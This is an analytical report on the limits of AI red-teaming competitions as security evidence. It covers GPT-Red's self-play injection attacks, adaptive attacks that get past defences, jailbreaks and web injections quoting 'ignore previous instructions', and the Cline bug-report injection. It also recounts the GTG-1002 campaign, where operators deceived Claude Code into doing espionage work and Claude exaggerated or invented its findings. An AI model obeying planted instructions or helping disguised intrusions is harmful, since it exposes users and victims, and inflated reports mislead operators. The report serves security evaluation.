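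Shea-Blymyer won the prize for the best single submission. He started with a jailbreak that switched between languages, then noticed that the documentation didn't cover legal advice. He asked the model about laws that didn't exist, and it summarised them confidently. His first report had eight such prompts, and the judges asked for 20. After he supplied them, the organisers added a warning to the documentation that the model may give professional advice but isn't a substitute for a qualified professional.

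Users learned from the flaw report about a whole kind of use to avoid, whereas a count of successful attacks would have recorded 20 more breaks. While handling the reports, the judges also found a mistake in the event's setup. They had expected the safety filter to block harmful requests, but it only asked OLMo to answer again with added instructions to refuse.

CSET (2024) reported that judges worked nonstop through the weekend to assess every report by hand. On the second day they restricted submissions to English because they had trouble grading Japanese and Korean. This excluded attacks in other languages, which real attackers are free to use.

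The method also produces no success rate, so it can't rank OLMo against other models. The judges came from the Allen Institute for AI, which developed OLMo, and from its partner in the safety programme, so the developer helped decide which criticisms of its model were valid.

The bigger weakness is that a model's behaviour counted as a flaw only if it broke a promise in the documentation. The organisers had deliberately written documentation that OLMo couldn't satisfy, which gave entrants plenty to attack. The Allen Institute had already ruled out legal advice in another document that entrants hadn't seen, so part of the winning flaw was an omission from the event's documentation. A company that promised very little could run the same competition and receive hardly any valid reports, however badly its model behaved.

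## Human competitors compared with automated attackers

Any count of successes in a competition includes only attacks that competitors thought of and had time to try. The most direct way to find out what they missed is to have a stronger or more patient attacker try the same targets. Programs can now write, test and revise attacks without human help, and two groups of researchers have compared such programs with people from public competitions. The people did better in one comparison, and the program did much better in the other.

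### GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find prompt injections and keeps for internal use. According to *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the company started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much computing power on the attacker as on the reinforcement learning of a recent commercial model.

The researchers used self-play, in which the attacker and the models it attacks train against each other. Each round begins with an ordinary task for the defending agent, such as searching the web or editing code. The attacker gets a goal, such as making the agent send out private data, and one place where it may put text. It writes a text, tries it on the defender, and revises it based on what the defender did. Once the attacker submits a final version, the training software discards the practice runs, checks that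 the attack stayed within the rules, and runs it. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for ignoring it and finishing the user's task. Training then adjusts both models, so each faces a slightly stronger opponent in the next round.

In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, as the automated tools did in the study by He and colleagues. Adding defenders with different weaknesses led it to probe each one.

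Practice against the target helps attackers a great deal. In a separate experiment, Wallace and colleagues gave an attacker a fixed number of tries. It succeeded more often when it could learn from each try than when the tries were independent, and this advantage grew with the number of tries. The 3/n rule therefore underestimates the risk from an attacker who learns between tries.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an internal copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, with scenarios that differed from those GPT-Red had trained on. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the model succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human competitors.

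### What the 13% measures

The Arena's published data show that people broke GPT-5.1 in at least 35% of the original scenarios, although the announcement seems to put the share at 13%. For their reruns, Dziemian and colleagues kept up to nine successful attacks per scenario on each model. They kept 109 that had broken GPT-5.1, which must come from at least 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted. The true share is higher than 35% because GPT-5.1 joined only for the second main wave, so competitors faced it in fewer than 37 scenarios. If that wave held half of the 37, people broke GPT-5.1 in at least 70% of the scenarios they could try.

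The 13% can't be a rate per attempt either, since even the weakest model's rate in the Arena was only 8.5%. Wallace and colleagues call it an average success rate and describe the human side as a dataset of human-written attacks. Most likely, OpenAI replayed those attacks against GPT-5.1 and about one in eight worked.

Most of the human attacks had probably never been aimed at GPT-5.1. Of the 2,679 attacks that Dziemian and colleagues kept, more than 2,000 had broken models outside the Claude and GPT families, and those models were generally easier to hijack. Attacks on GPT models worked again at least half the time in the reruns, so a set of only attacks on GPT-5.1 should have scored far above 13%. If this explanation is right, OpenAI compared human attacks written mostly for other models with attacks that GPT-Red wrote for GPT-5.1 after practising on it.

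Competitors also made fewer attempts on GPT-5.1 than on any other model, so they had less chance to tailor an attack to it.

The two sides also had different resources. Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-Red's practice runs as limited in number, while the competitors together probably made thousands of attempts on GPT-5.1. But GPT-Red got more information from each attempt. During training it often received the defender's probability for each word, along with feedback from AI judges, whereas a competitor testing an attack in the Arena saw only the agent's response. GPT-Red had also trained against a range of OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5, so it had long practice on models closely related to its target, which was anonymised for the competitors. If OpenAI's copy dropped the rule that an attack must stay hidden from the user, GPT-Red's task was also easier.

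OpenAI is reporting on its own tool and benefits if the tool looks formidable, because it used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 and presents GPT-5.6's resistance to it as a sign of progress. Nobody outside the company can repeat the test. The 84% failure rate reflects badly on GPT-5.1, though, which makes that half of the comparison easier to believe. Wallace and colleagues also caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, since people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it would miss.

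The 84% figure is more useful because GPT-5.1 belongs to one of the two model families that resisted attacks best in the Arena, yet a patient attacker still got through in most scenarios. A buyer who relied on the Arena's low attack success rates for GPT models would have badly underestimated such an attacker.

Some of this strength doesn't depend on special training. An ordinary GPT-5.5, asked for a single attack without practice, did about as well as the human average. It did much better once it could practise on the target, though GPT-Red did better still with the same number of practice runs. Someone with a good general model and access to the target could therefore achieve some of GPT-Red's success, provided the model didn't refuse the request.

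Competitors already knew the general idea behind at least one of GPT-Red's discoveries. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with finding a new class of attack that imitates the model's own reasoning, and reports success rates above 95% for it on GPT-5.1. Arena competitors had used the same general idea in nearly 14,000 attempts in late 2025. It had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified, at only 4.3%. The settings differed, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Still, most competitors seem to have lacked the patience or the feedback to refine the idea.

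### Practising on a copy

OpenAI also had GPT-Red attack an AI agent, made by Andon Labs, that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red got a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, getting the agent to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order.

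Anyone watching the real machine would have seen only the finished attack. A company that counts thousands of failed attempts on its live product therefore doesn't know how many more attackers made on their own copies. This is another reason to be cautious about the 6,000 failed emails to the OpenClaw assistant, since a serious attacker could install OpenClaw at home and test attacks there.

In another test, GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 each tried to get a coding agent to leak data in ten tasks. GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easier tasks but stalled on the harder ones, while GPT-Red kept making progress. So a company that tests its product with a weak automated attacker may stop finding successful attacks and wrongly conclude that none remain.

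### People against a search program

In October 2025, nine months before GPT-Red, people outperformed a program in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of these defences. Many had tested them on fixed lists of known attacks, or with general-purpose tools that took no account of how the defence worked.

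Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence adds markers to help a model tell trusted from untrusted text. Standard attacks got past it as little as 1% of the time, but adapted ones did so more than 95% of the time. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent twice and compares the results to detect planted instructions. An automated attacker that knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one that knew exactly how it worked succeeded 95% of the time.

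For prompt injection, the researchers mostly used an automated search. A language model proposed new versions of an attack, another model scored the results, and the program kept the best versions as starting points for the next round. The search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

They also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges, 10 models and $20,000 in prizes. In 29 scenarios, the competitors and the automated search faced the same defence and the same model. At least one competitor succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

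Individual participants did less well. Only three tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

The crowd also had more chances, with up to about 500 people working on a scenario while the search ran only once. If each run had an independent 69% chance of breaking any given scenario, three runs would break about 97% of them. The real gain would be smaller because some scenarios are harder than others, but Nasr and colleagues expect that repeated runs would help considerably. They also note that counting attempts is a poor way to compare the two sides, since a program can make many more attempts than a person in the same time.

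A different measure could have reversed the result. Nasr and colleagues list the share of human submissions that succeeded for 30 combinations of defence and model. The share ranges from 0.0% to 43.7%, with a simple average of about 8%. By this measure, the search would have beaten people by 69% to 8%, instead of losing to them by 69% to 100%. The 8% slightly understates people's success relative to the search, because a submission counted only if the agent also finished the user's task, a condition the search didn't have to meet. OpenAI's 13% for the human side appears to be the same kind of average.

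Average human success rates are unreliable for another reason. In 17 of the 30 combinations, people succeeded more often with the defence in place than without it. The defences are unlikely to have made the models so much more vulnerable. Perhaps different people tried the two versions, or competitors learned from attacking one version and applied it to the other.

Automated attackers have probably improved since 2025, but these two studies can't show whether automated attackers have overtaken people, because one counted any success by anyone and the other apparently averaged over attacks. A fair test would give a group of people and a program the same information about the same model, and report the share of scenarios each side broke at least once within a stated number of tries.

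### Competitions that ban automation

Some organisers forbid programs like these. In Huntr's *Inside Job*, a $15,000 challenge that closed on 14 September 2026, competitors tried to get three AI agents in a test environment to reveal secrets. Its "one hard rule" was that people had to type every attack by hand, as in Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming challenge. Anyone who used bots, scripts or other automated tools would lose their standing and face a ban.

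Organisers have sensible reasons to restrict automated tools, since a program can flood a server with attempts and a script could win a prize meant for human skill. But these rules also limit what the results show about attackers who use such tools. Huntr's prizes narrowed the evidence further, because almost a third of the money went to the shortest successful prompts. Competitors who are shortening an attack that already works aren't looking for a new one, and a real attacker has little reason to care how long the prompt is.

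Organisers can't fully enforce a human-only rule either. They could use logs to detect an account sending a hundred messages a minute, but not a competitor who asks a chatbot for ideas and types in the best one. So a result labelled "human only" probably excludes large automated searches and includes an unknown amount of help from AI.

### AI agents as contestants

AI already does much of the work in traditional hacking contests. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top team at Insomni'hack, a contest in the 2025–26 season, solved 27 of 30 challenges using AI. The other three were one of about eight gigabytes that organisers had to hand out physically, a video game on a real console, and one that required players to manipulate the organisers in person.

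The researchers, who run the competition programme of a student security society at the University of Warwick, also asked the organisers of a beginners' contest about their AI policy. The organisers replied that they needed no policy and that language models weren't much help. Afterwards the researchers built an agent as an experiment, and it solved twenty of the contest's challenges in under ten minutes.

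This evidence is mostly observational, drawn from the researchers' own playing experience, public discussions and three interviews, and teams that use AI still have people on them. Macaulay and colleagues found that agents struggled with unusual cryptography and with flaws specific to one application, but they call this a snapshot, and it may not hold for newer models. Solving software puzzles also doesn't prove that an agent can hijack another agent. GPT-Red is better evidence of that. Still, organisers can no longer assume that a ban on automation excludes only crude scripts, because it may also exclude some of the strongest attackers available.

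Macaulay and colleagues argue that organisers should decide what a competition is for before deciding whether to allow AI. Organisers have good reason to restrict it if the aim is to develop or certify human skill, but not if the aim is to reach the flag as fast as possible. By the same reasoning, a company testing whether its product is secure should welcome automated attackers, because it wants to learn of any weaknesses, whoever finds them. A ban may be right for a contest of human skill, but the company then shouldn't present the result as a test against everyone who might attack.

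### Reading a human-only result

If competitors break a system by hand, the ban on automated tools makes the finding stronger, because people can find the weakness without special software. Attackers who have such software can presumably find the weakness too.

If no competitor breaks the system, the result covers only the attacks that people tried by hand. An automated search with the budget Nasr and colleagues used could have made up to 29,600 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across the Arena's 37 scenarios, while the competitors made about 12,000. The search would also have used its failed attempts in each scenario to guide later ones.

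How much a competition with only human attackers understates the danger depends partly on whether real attackers can practise. Anyone can open an account with a popular assistant or install a coding agent, then test attacks on his own account or installation until one works. The provider may notice and ban him, but not if the software and the model both run on his own computer. A company's private assistant is harder to practise on, because outsiders can't see its instructions or its replies. An attacker may have to send a single attack without testing it first, and GPT-5.5 was no better than the average human at that.

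Organisers could deal with much of this by running an automated attacker after the human competition, on the scenarios that nobody broke. Gray Swan already has one called Shade, which developers have used to evaluate new models, according to Dziemian and colleagues. The organisers would have to publish how many queries the program made and what feedback it received, since a program that stops after ten tries adds little.

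Relying only on an automated attacker would also be a mistake. GPT-Red's researchers told it what to achieve and where to put its text, so it could not have discovered that the real weakness was somewhere else. In the 2025 comparison, a company relying on one run of the automated search would have concluded that nine of the 29 scenarios were secure, although people had broken all nine.

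## How real attackers differ from competitors

Competitors attack what the organiser offers them, during the event, and hand over what they find to get paid. Real attackers don't have these limits, but they also have no judge to tell them whether an attack worked, no description of the goal and no permission. Some steps of an attack are easier for competitors and others for real attackers, as the best-known real campaign run through an AI product illustrates.

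### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

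People chose the targets. A framework the group had built then split each attack into small technical jobs and passed them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude it was doing defensive testing. Claude mapped networks, found and exploited weaknesses, collected passwords, and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value.

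Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself, judging by the pace and volume of its requests. The operators approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of what to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as claiming to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

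The activity went on long enough to be detected. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The report gives no start date for the campaign, so readers can't tell how long the group worked before anyone noticed.

CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who also pointed out that the report had no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help defenders recognise an intruder. He added that existing tools already detect the techniques in the report. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had really speeded up or how often people had to intervene.

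Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared the indicators privately with partners. He also told CyberScoop that people had built the framework and that building it was the hardest part of the system. The 80% to 90% figure covers the tactical work, so it leaves out the part that took the most human skill. Klein estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI.

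Outsiders can't check these percentages. But the comparison with competitions depends only on the steps the group took, which the critics quoted didn't dispute.

| What the group did | Whether a competition would test it |
|---|---|
| Posed as security firms to get Claude's help | Yes, in a jailbreaking event |
| Split the attack into jobs that looked harmless | Rarely, because judges look for a forbidden outcome in one conversation |
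| Broke into organisations' systems | Partly, in hacking contests that use practice targets |
| Used stolen passwords to go further into a network | Seldom |
| Sorted the stolen data and passed access to other teams | No |
| Avoided a ban while sending thousands of requests | No, because competitors have permission |

Organisers would find it hard to score the second step. Security firms scan networks and test passwords for their clients every day, so a model that refused all such jobs would be useless to them. The attack was a crime because the target hadn't agreed to it, which Claude couldn't tell from the conversation. A model that does well in a jailbreaking competition could still do most of what GTG-1002 asked.

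The last row of the table has the opposite effect. Anthropic stopped the group by watching accounts over time, a defence that competitors normally don't face. Someone who judged Claude only by its answers to individual requests would have underestimated Anthropic's ability to stop the campaign, although the bans came too late for several victims.

### What attackers can do that competitors can't

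Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) added cases from the previous nine months. It covers only attackers whom Anthropic caught using its models, and Anthropic chose the most notable cases. These cases are good evidence of what attackers do, but not of how often they do it.

In one case, a Russian-speaking group that had previously robbed hotel-booking and financial technology platforms used prompt injection against an AI vendor, planting instructions in its automated evaluation system. The attack exposed the system's credentials, including the keys the vendor used to pay for models from several AI companies. The group then used the stolen keys to run its attacks and tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in about four days.

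In an arena, the first step would have counted as one successful attack, and the competitor would have moved on to the next scenario. For this group, it made the later attacks possible and made them look like the vendor's own activity. If an organiser gives each success one point, the scores don't distinguish successes that lead nowhere from those that enable further attacks.

Real attackers also choose their targets. If an attack has an independent 5% chance of working on any one company, an attacker who tries it on 30 companies has a 79% chance of succeeding at least once. This is bad for the industry, but a well-defended company may benefit because attackers who only want money can go elsewhere. A competition measures how well a particular system holds up once people have decided to attack it, but not whether real attackers would choose to attack it.

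Attackers can also avoid the AI system altogether. According to Anthropic, none of the cyber operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, and AI let them work faster and target more victims at once. A Russian espionage group compromised at least three suppliers of hotel guest Wi-Fi to reach officials and drone manufacturers who stayed at the hotels. A test of those officials' own systems would not have covered the hotel's Wi-Fi supplier.

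Attackers can also keep a discovery for later. A Chinese-speaking group had AI agents search network and security products for unknown flaws around the clock, and one of its workflows found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The group kept working exploits in a private collection. Arena rules prevent competitors from holding attacks back, since Gray Swan passes successful ones to the developers, who can then train against them. An attacker with no deadline can wait until a company connects its assistant to something valuable.

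### What competitors get that attackers don't

Competitors in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena knew their goal, saw the agent's reply to every attempt, and could revise their text as often as they liked. A real attacker who plants text on a web page may never learn whether an agent read it.

Some attackers create their own feedback. The Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. The Chinese-speaking group tested its exploits in a lab on copies of the products they targeted.

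A real attacker can't easily make up for lacking the permission that competitors have to keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of working. A competitor who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and can keep going. If each attempt by a real attacker also has a 5% chance of getting him blocked for good, his chance of succeeding before that happens is only one in six, however many times he tries. Judging this attacker only by the competition's 1% success rate would greatly overstate the danger he poses.

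The calculation assumes that a block is final, but in practice it often isn't. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. He got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations on his list. Banning a stolen key shuts out its real owner, but the attacker can switch to another.

Real attackers also fail often. GTG-1002 broke into only a handful of its roughly 30 targets. The group that attacked the AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed.

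These figures are shares of organisations, each of which may have faced many attempts. The hacktivist's one in three therefore isn't comparable with an attack success rate of a few percent per attempt. It is closer to the share of scenarios that someone broke at least once, though no organiser can say how closely those scenarios resemble a criminal's list of victims.

### Prompt injections on the open web

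Researchers can also look directly for real indirect prompt injection attacks, because some are on public web pages. Three groups published such searches in 2026.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports the largest published count of indirect prompt injections. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for known phrases like "ignore previous instructions", then removed tutorials and news articles about the subject by hand. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searches of two databases of internet-facing servers brought the total to 15,387.

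Most of the people who placed injections in the Common Crawl data were hardly attackers. Site operators had placed about 80% of the injections on their own sites, and many wanted to keep AI crawlers from reusing their content or to catch bots filling in forms. The most common aim was to disrupt the AI system, typically by making it produce random or endless text. Only 13 of the 15,387 injections were meant to steal data. People copied heavily, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the total.

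Few of these texts would achieve much. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models had to summarise pages containing injections. The injections succeeded most often, in 8% of trials, on smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the model received the page with its structure preserved, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

Google also searched Common Crawl and reached a similar conclusion in April 2026. It found pranks and attempts to promote businesses in AI search results or deter AI agents. The few attempts at data theft were simple, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. But detections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no totals with this figure, so the increase could be a small number of pages.

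*Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives a more alarming account and describes the technique as "actively weaponized". Its most worrying example was a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it. Other pages tried to make agents buy running shoes, donate money or send $5,000 to the page's owner. Still, the most common aim in Unit 42's data was to produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI moderation (9.5%).

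Unit 42 classified the pages by what their authors wanted, but some of the commands to delete a database look like jokes in the page's source code. It knew of no confirmed case in which an attack like the one on the ad reviewer had worked against a system in use. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against such pages. Still, the examples show that some authors want money, which could easily be missed in the larger counts.

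Help Net Security covered Google's findings the same week under the headline *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of one page in 124,000. An agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would meet one of these injections about every four months. If 3.2% of them worked, the average rate in the Arena, the agent would obey one about every eleven years, and the result would most likely be some random numbers.

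An attack success rate from a competition is a very poor forecast of how often an agent will be harmed on today's web, because most web injections are much cruder than the Arena's attacks and most agents will rarely encounter an injection. If a vendor quotes the Arena's 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro as the chance that a customer's agent gets hijacked, the vendor is overstating the risk by several orders of magnitude.

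Low counts are much weaker evidence about skilled attackers, though. Google's search and the one by Khodayari and colleagues both started from familiar phrases, so they mostly found people who used them. Nearly all the injections in the larger study directly told the model to drop its task, as expected from search terms that included "ignore previous instructions". Both searches would have missed a planted product review that reads like an ordinary one. Neither covered private email or documents, where an attacker targeting a particular victim would put the text, and Google's also missed most social media.

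The numbers could also change quickly. The group that attacked 30 AI companies in four days found one method that worked and reused it with small changes. A forecast of the risk to those companies based on the previous month's attacks would have been badly wrong. A competition is a better guide than the web searches to what happens when a group like that attacks, but a worse guide to an ordinary day.

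### What a working attack is worth

Gray Swan's 2025 Agent Red Teaming challenge and the Arena each paid about $86 per participant. The challenge paid less than $3 per successful attack, and the Arena paid less than $5.

Hardly anyone earned the average, since only 161 people, about 8% of those who took part in 2025, won anything. The top ten in Gray Swan's ranking won almost $54,000, or 31% of the money. Their totals ranged from about $2,600 to $9,300, which is decent pay for a month of evening work. They also won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI, which may have mattered more to some of them than the money.

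Bug bounties can pay much more for a single finding, up to $15,000 in Anthropic's two-month test of classifiers. Private buyers of exploits pay for secrecy as well as for the flaw, since an exploit loses its value once the vendor fixes the flaw. A prompt injection would probably be a risky purchase, because the next model update might stop it from working.

Criminals hope for much larger sums than competitors win. Before it turned to AI companies, the Russian-speaking group demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million after stealing about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone paid, but even a 1% chance of receiving $2 million is worth $20,000 on average, more than twice what anyone in the 2025 top ten won. The theft didn't involve a prompt injection, but a hijacked agent with access to the same data could be worth as much.

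A person who already lives by extortion therefore has little reason to use a good attack in a competition. He would earn a few thousand dollars at best and show the developers how to stop him. Most competitors are students or security professionals who would never commit a crime, so they weigh the prize against earning nothing rather than against the $20,000.

Honest competitors can also have a reason to withhold a technique. Gray Swan's next prize pool is $300,000, more than seven times the Arena's. Someone who found a strong technique on the last day of the Arena could have saved it for the next competition, though newer models might have resisted it.

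Some people both report flaws and exploit them. One extortionist in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. He also appeared to read other people's bounty reports to plan his attacks. Someone who reports one flaw to a company may know of others he hasn't reported.

Withholding attacks from a competition matters most when nobody breaks the target, because the organiser can't tell whether the defence was strong or the prize was too small to attract anyone who could break the defence. A larger prize helps, but it would have to be implausibly large to attract a criminal who expects to make millions.

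### CAISI's case for competitions

Despite these differences, CAISI regards competitions as a key way to make security tests more like real attacks, because human competitors, unlike a fixed benchmark, can adapt their attacks to the target. CAISI helped analyse the Arena's results, so it has a stake in the method, but unlike Gray Swan it has no product to sell.

The argument is strong where it applies. Nasr and colleagues showed this by breaking defences that had looked secure when their developers tested them, and the public competition in the same study also exposed the weaknesses.

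CAISI says competitions are a better opportunity than static tests to see how defences hold up. It doesn't claim that a competition's success rate predicts how often attacks will succeed in real use, and Dziemian and colleagues, who include CAISI staff, warn against interpreting the rate that way.

The argument's weak point is that it covers only one kind of adaptation, in which competitors change their text to suit a model. GTG-1002 adapted by splitting up its requests, and the group that stole the AI vendor's keys did so by using them against the next victim. In neither case would a better-worded prompt have been the main improvement. Competitions are closer than benchmarks to real adversaries in how people attack the model, but barely closer in how they attack everything around it.

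On today's web, a fixed benchmark may even be the more realistic test. If 54 templates account for 95% of the injections researchers have found, an agent that resists those templates will resist nearly all known injections. A developer can run that test in an afternoon and should run it on every version. That test is not enough if the agent can reach anything worth stealing, because an attacker who wants it will not use the templates.

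## New versions, fixes and repeated testing

A competition result describes one version of a system, and AI developers replace versions quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest model to hijack in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, but it already had a successor, Gemini 3 Pro, when Gray Swan published the results in March 2026. The Decoder had reported on Gray Swan's tests of the newer model in November 2025.

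The pace hasn't slowed since. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched on 1 December 2026, lists five new Google and OpenAI models dated between 10 and 18 November. Three of those dates fall within Gray Swan's newest competition, which ran from 16 to 27 November. GPT-6.1 Terra resisted attacks best in that competition, but OpenAI was already numbering its models 6.2 by then.

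Changes are harder to notice when the name stays the same. A company can rewrite the standing instructions it gives its model (the system prompt), retrain a filter or connect a new tool without telling anyone. A single setting can also affect the results. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the Arena's attacks on Kimi K2, 35% worked with step-by-step reasoning off and 30% with it on.

Rankings also go out of date. In the Arena, Google's only entrant came last. By December 2026, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon were the hardest models on the tracker to hijack, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks. A buyer who had ruled out Google because of its Arena result would have missed the tracker's most resistant models. Anthropic's models have stayed at or near the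 top of the rankings throughout, so a developer's record is some evidence of how well its models resist attack, but weaker evidence than a current test.

### Replaying old attacks on a new model

The easiest way to update a result is to replay the old attacks on the new version. Dziemian and colleagues replayed the 2,679 successful attacks they had kept, which worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro.

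The comparison is biased against the older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, because some of the attacks were in the collection for having worked on it, whereas no competitor had attacked Gemini 3 Pro. But the organisers kept at most nine attacks per model and scenario, so at most 369 could have come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 369 had worked again, about 36% of the attacks found on other models must have worked on it too. That is still more than twice the rate on Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model was better at resisting this collection.

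Gemini 3 Pro might not have resisted 84% of attacks that competitors wrote specifically for it. The reruns on Claude Opus 4.5 give an idea of how much more often attacks can work on the model they were found on. Only about 67 of the 2,679 attacks in the collection (2.5%) worked on Opus 4.5. Competitors had found 44 of the attacks on Opus 4.5 itself, and at least half of those worked again. So at most about 45 of the other 2,635 worked, or 1.7%.

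The 50% is high because competitors discarded every attack that failed, and they needed about 12,000 attempts to get some 60 successes. But a real attacker discards failures too. A tester who had only the other 2,635 attacks would have thought Opus 4.5 close to unbreakable and would not have known about the 44. Every tester who relies on the Arena's collection is in that position with Gemini 3 Pro. In Gray Swan's other test, which used very strong attacks, The Decoder reported success rates as high as 92% against Opus 4.5's rivals, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

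In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, opened a public leaderboard built from more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques. According to its announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a program combined the techniques into 1,000 random attacks per model, and experts guided another 500. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as biological weapons. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

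Yet if Penligent's account is right, the UK AI Security Institute kept finding universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before its launch. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had defended the model well against widely known techniques, and the institute's experts came up with others. But OpenAI may also have fixed those jailbreaks before FAR.AI's test, and the experts probably had help that outsiders don't get.

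FAR.AI puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for the two unbroken models at more than $14,200, compared with about $58 for Grok 4.5. The $14,200 is what FAR.AI spent before it gave up, and someone with a better idea could find one for much less. FAR.AI calls its standard a floor, since a model that passes isn't necessarily secure. Any model that fails is open to attack by anyone who can read the published techniques.

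### What a replay can prove

Replaying old attacks is useful for detecting that a new version is less secure, but less useful for showing that it is more secure. If attacks that used to fail start to work, the developer has a real problem, whatever new attacks people might invent.

According to SC Media, Cisco tested 15 models and then proposed that developers hold back a model for review if the attack success rate rises by more than three percentage points for the most effective techniques or the most vulnerable kinds of content. Cisco also wants a person to review any model whose success rates for single-message attacks and longer conversations differ by more than 15 points, as they did for eight of the 15.

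The three-point rule needs a large test. Cisco sent about 2,000 single messages to each model, which is enough to detect a three-point change in the overall rate. But it held only 1,456 longer conversations, or about 97 per model if it spread them evenly. If two versions are equally vulnerable, at 25%, and a developer tests each with 97 conversations, the new version will look at least three points worse about a third of the time by chance. Splitting the conversations by technique, as Cisco recommends, would make false alarms much more common.

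Luck can also make a useless fix look effective, because an attack may fail on a rerun even without a fix, as many of the Arena's did. If an attack works half the time and an update does nothing, a developer who replays the attack once still has an even chance of seeing it fail. Five failures in a row would happen by luck only about 3% of the time, so they are better evidence that the update worked. For an attack that works one time in ten, the developer would need 29 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

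A fair replay also runs the same attacks on the old version at the same time, as a control. Dziemian and colleagues did this by rerunning the collection on Gemini 2.5 Pro as well. Without that control, they would have known only that attacks which had all worked once now worked 16% of the time on a new model. Some of that drop would have happened on any model.

### The Cline compromise

Replaying an attack checks one route into a system. An attacker can exploit a flaw after it has become public, as in the case of Cline, an open-source coding assistant.

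On 21 December 2025 the Cline project added an AI agent, running on Claude, that read and answered the bug reports anyone can file on its GitHub page. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that the agent had far too many permissions. An attacker could make it run commands by planting text in the title of a bug report, and could then steal the credentials the project used to publish releases. The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) describes the flaw and what followed.

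On 17 February 2026, somebody used a stolen publishing token to release a new version of Cline's command-line tool. The only change was an instruction to install the OpenClaw assistant on the user's computer. Developers downloaded this version about 4,000 times in eight hours before the maintainers replaced it. OpenClaw isn't malicious, and one security researcher rated the overall impact as low, but the attacker could have used the same token to release a version that stole passwords.

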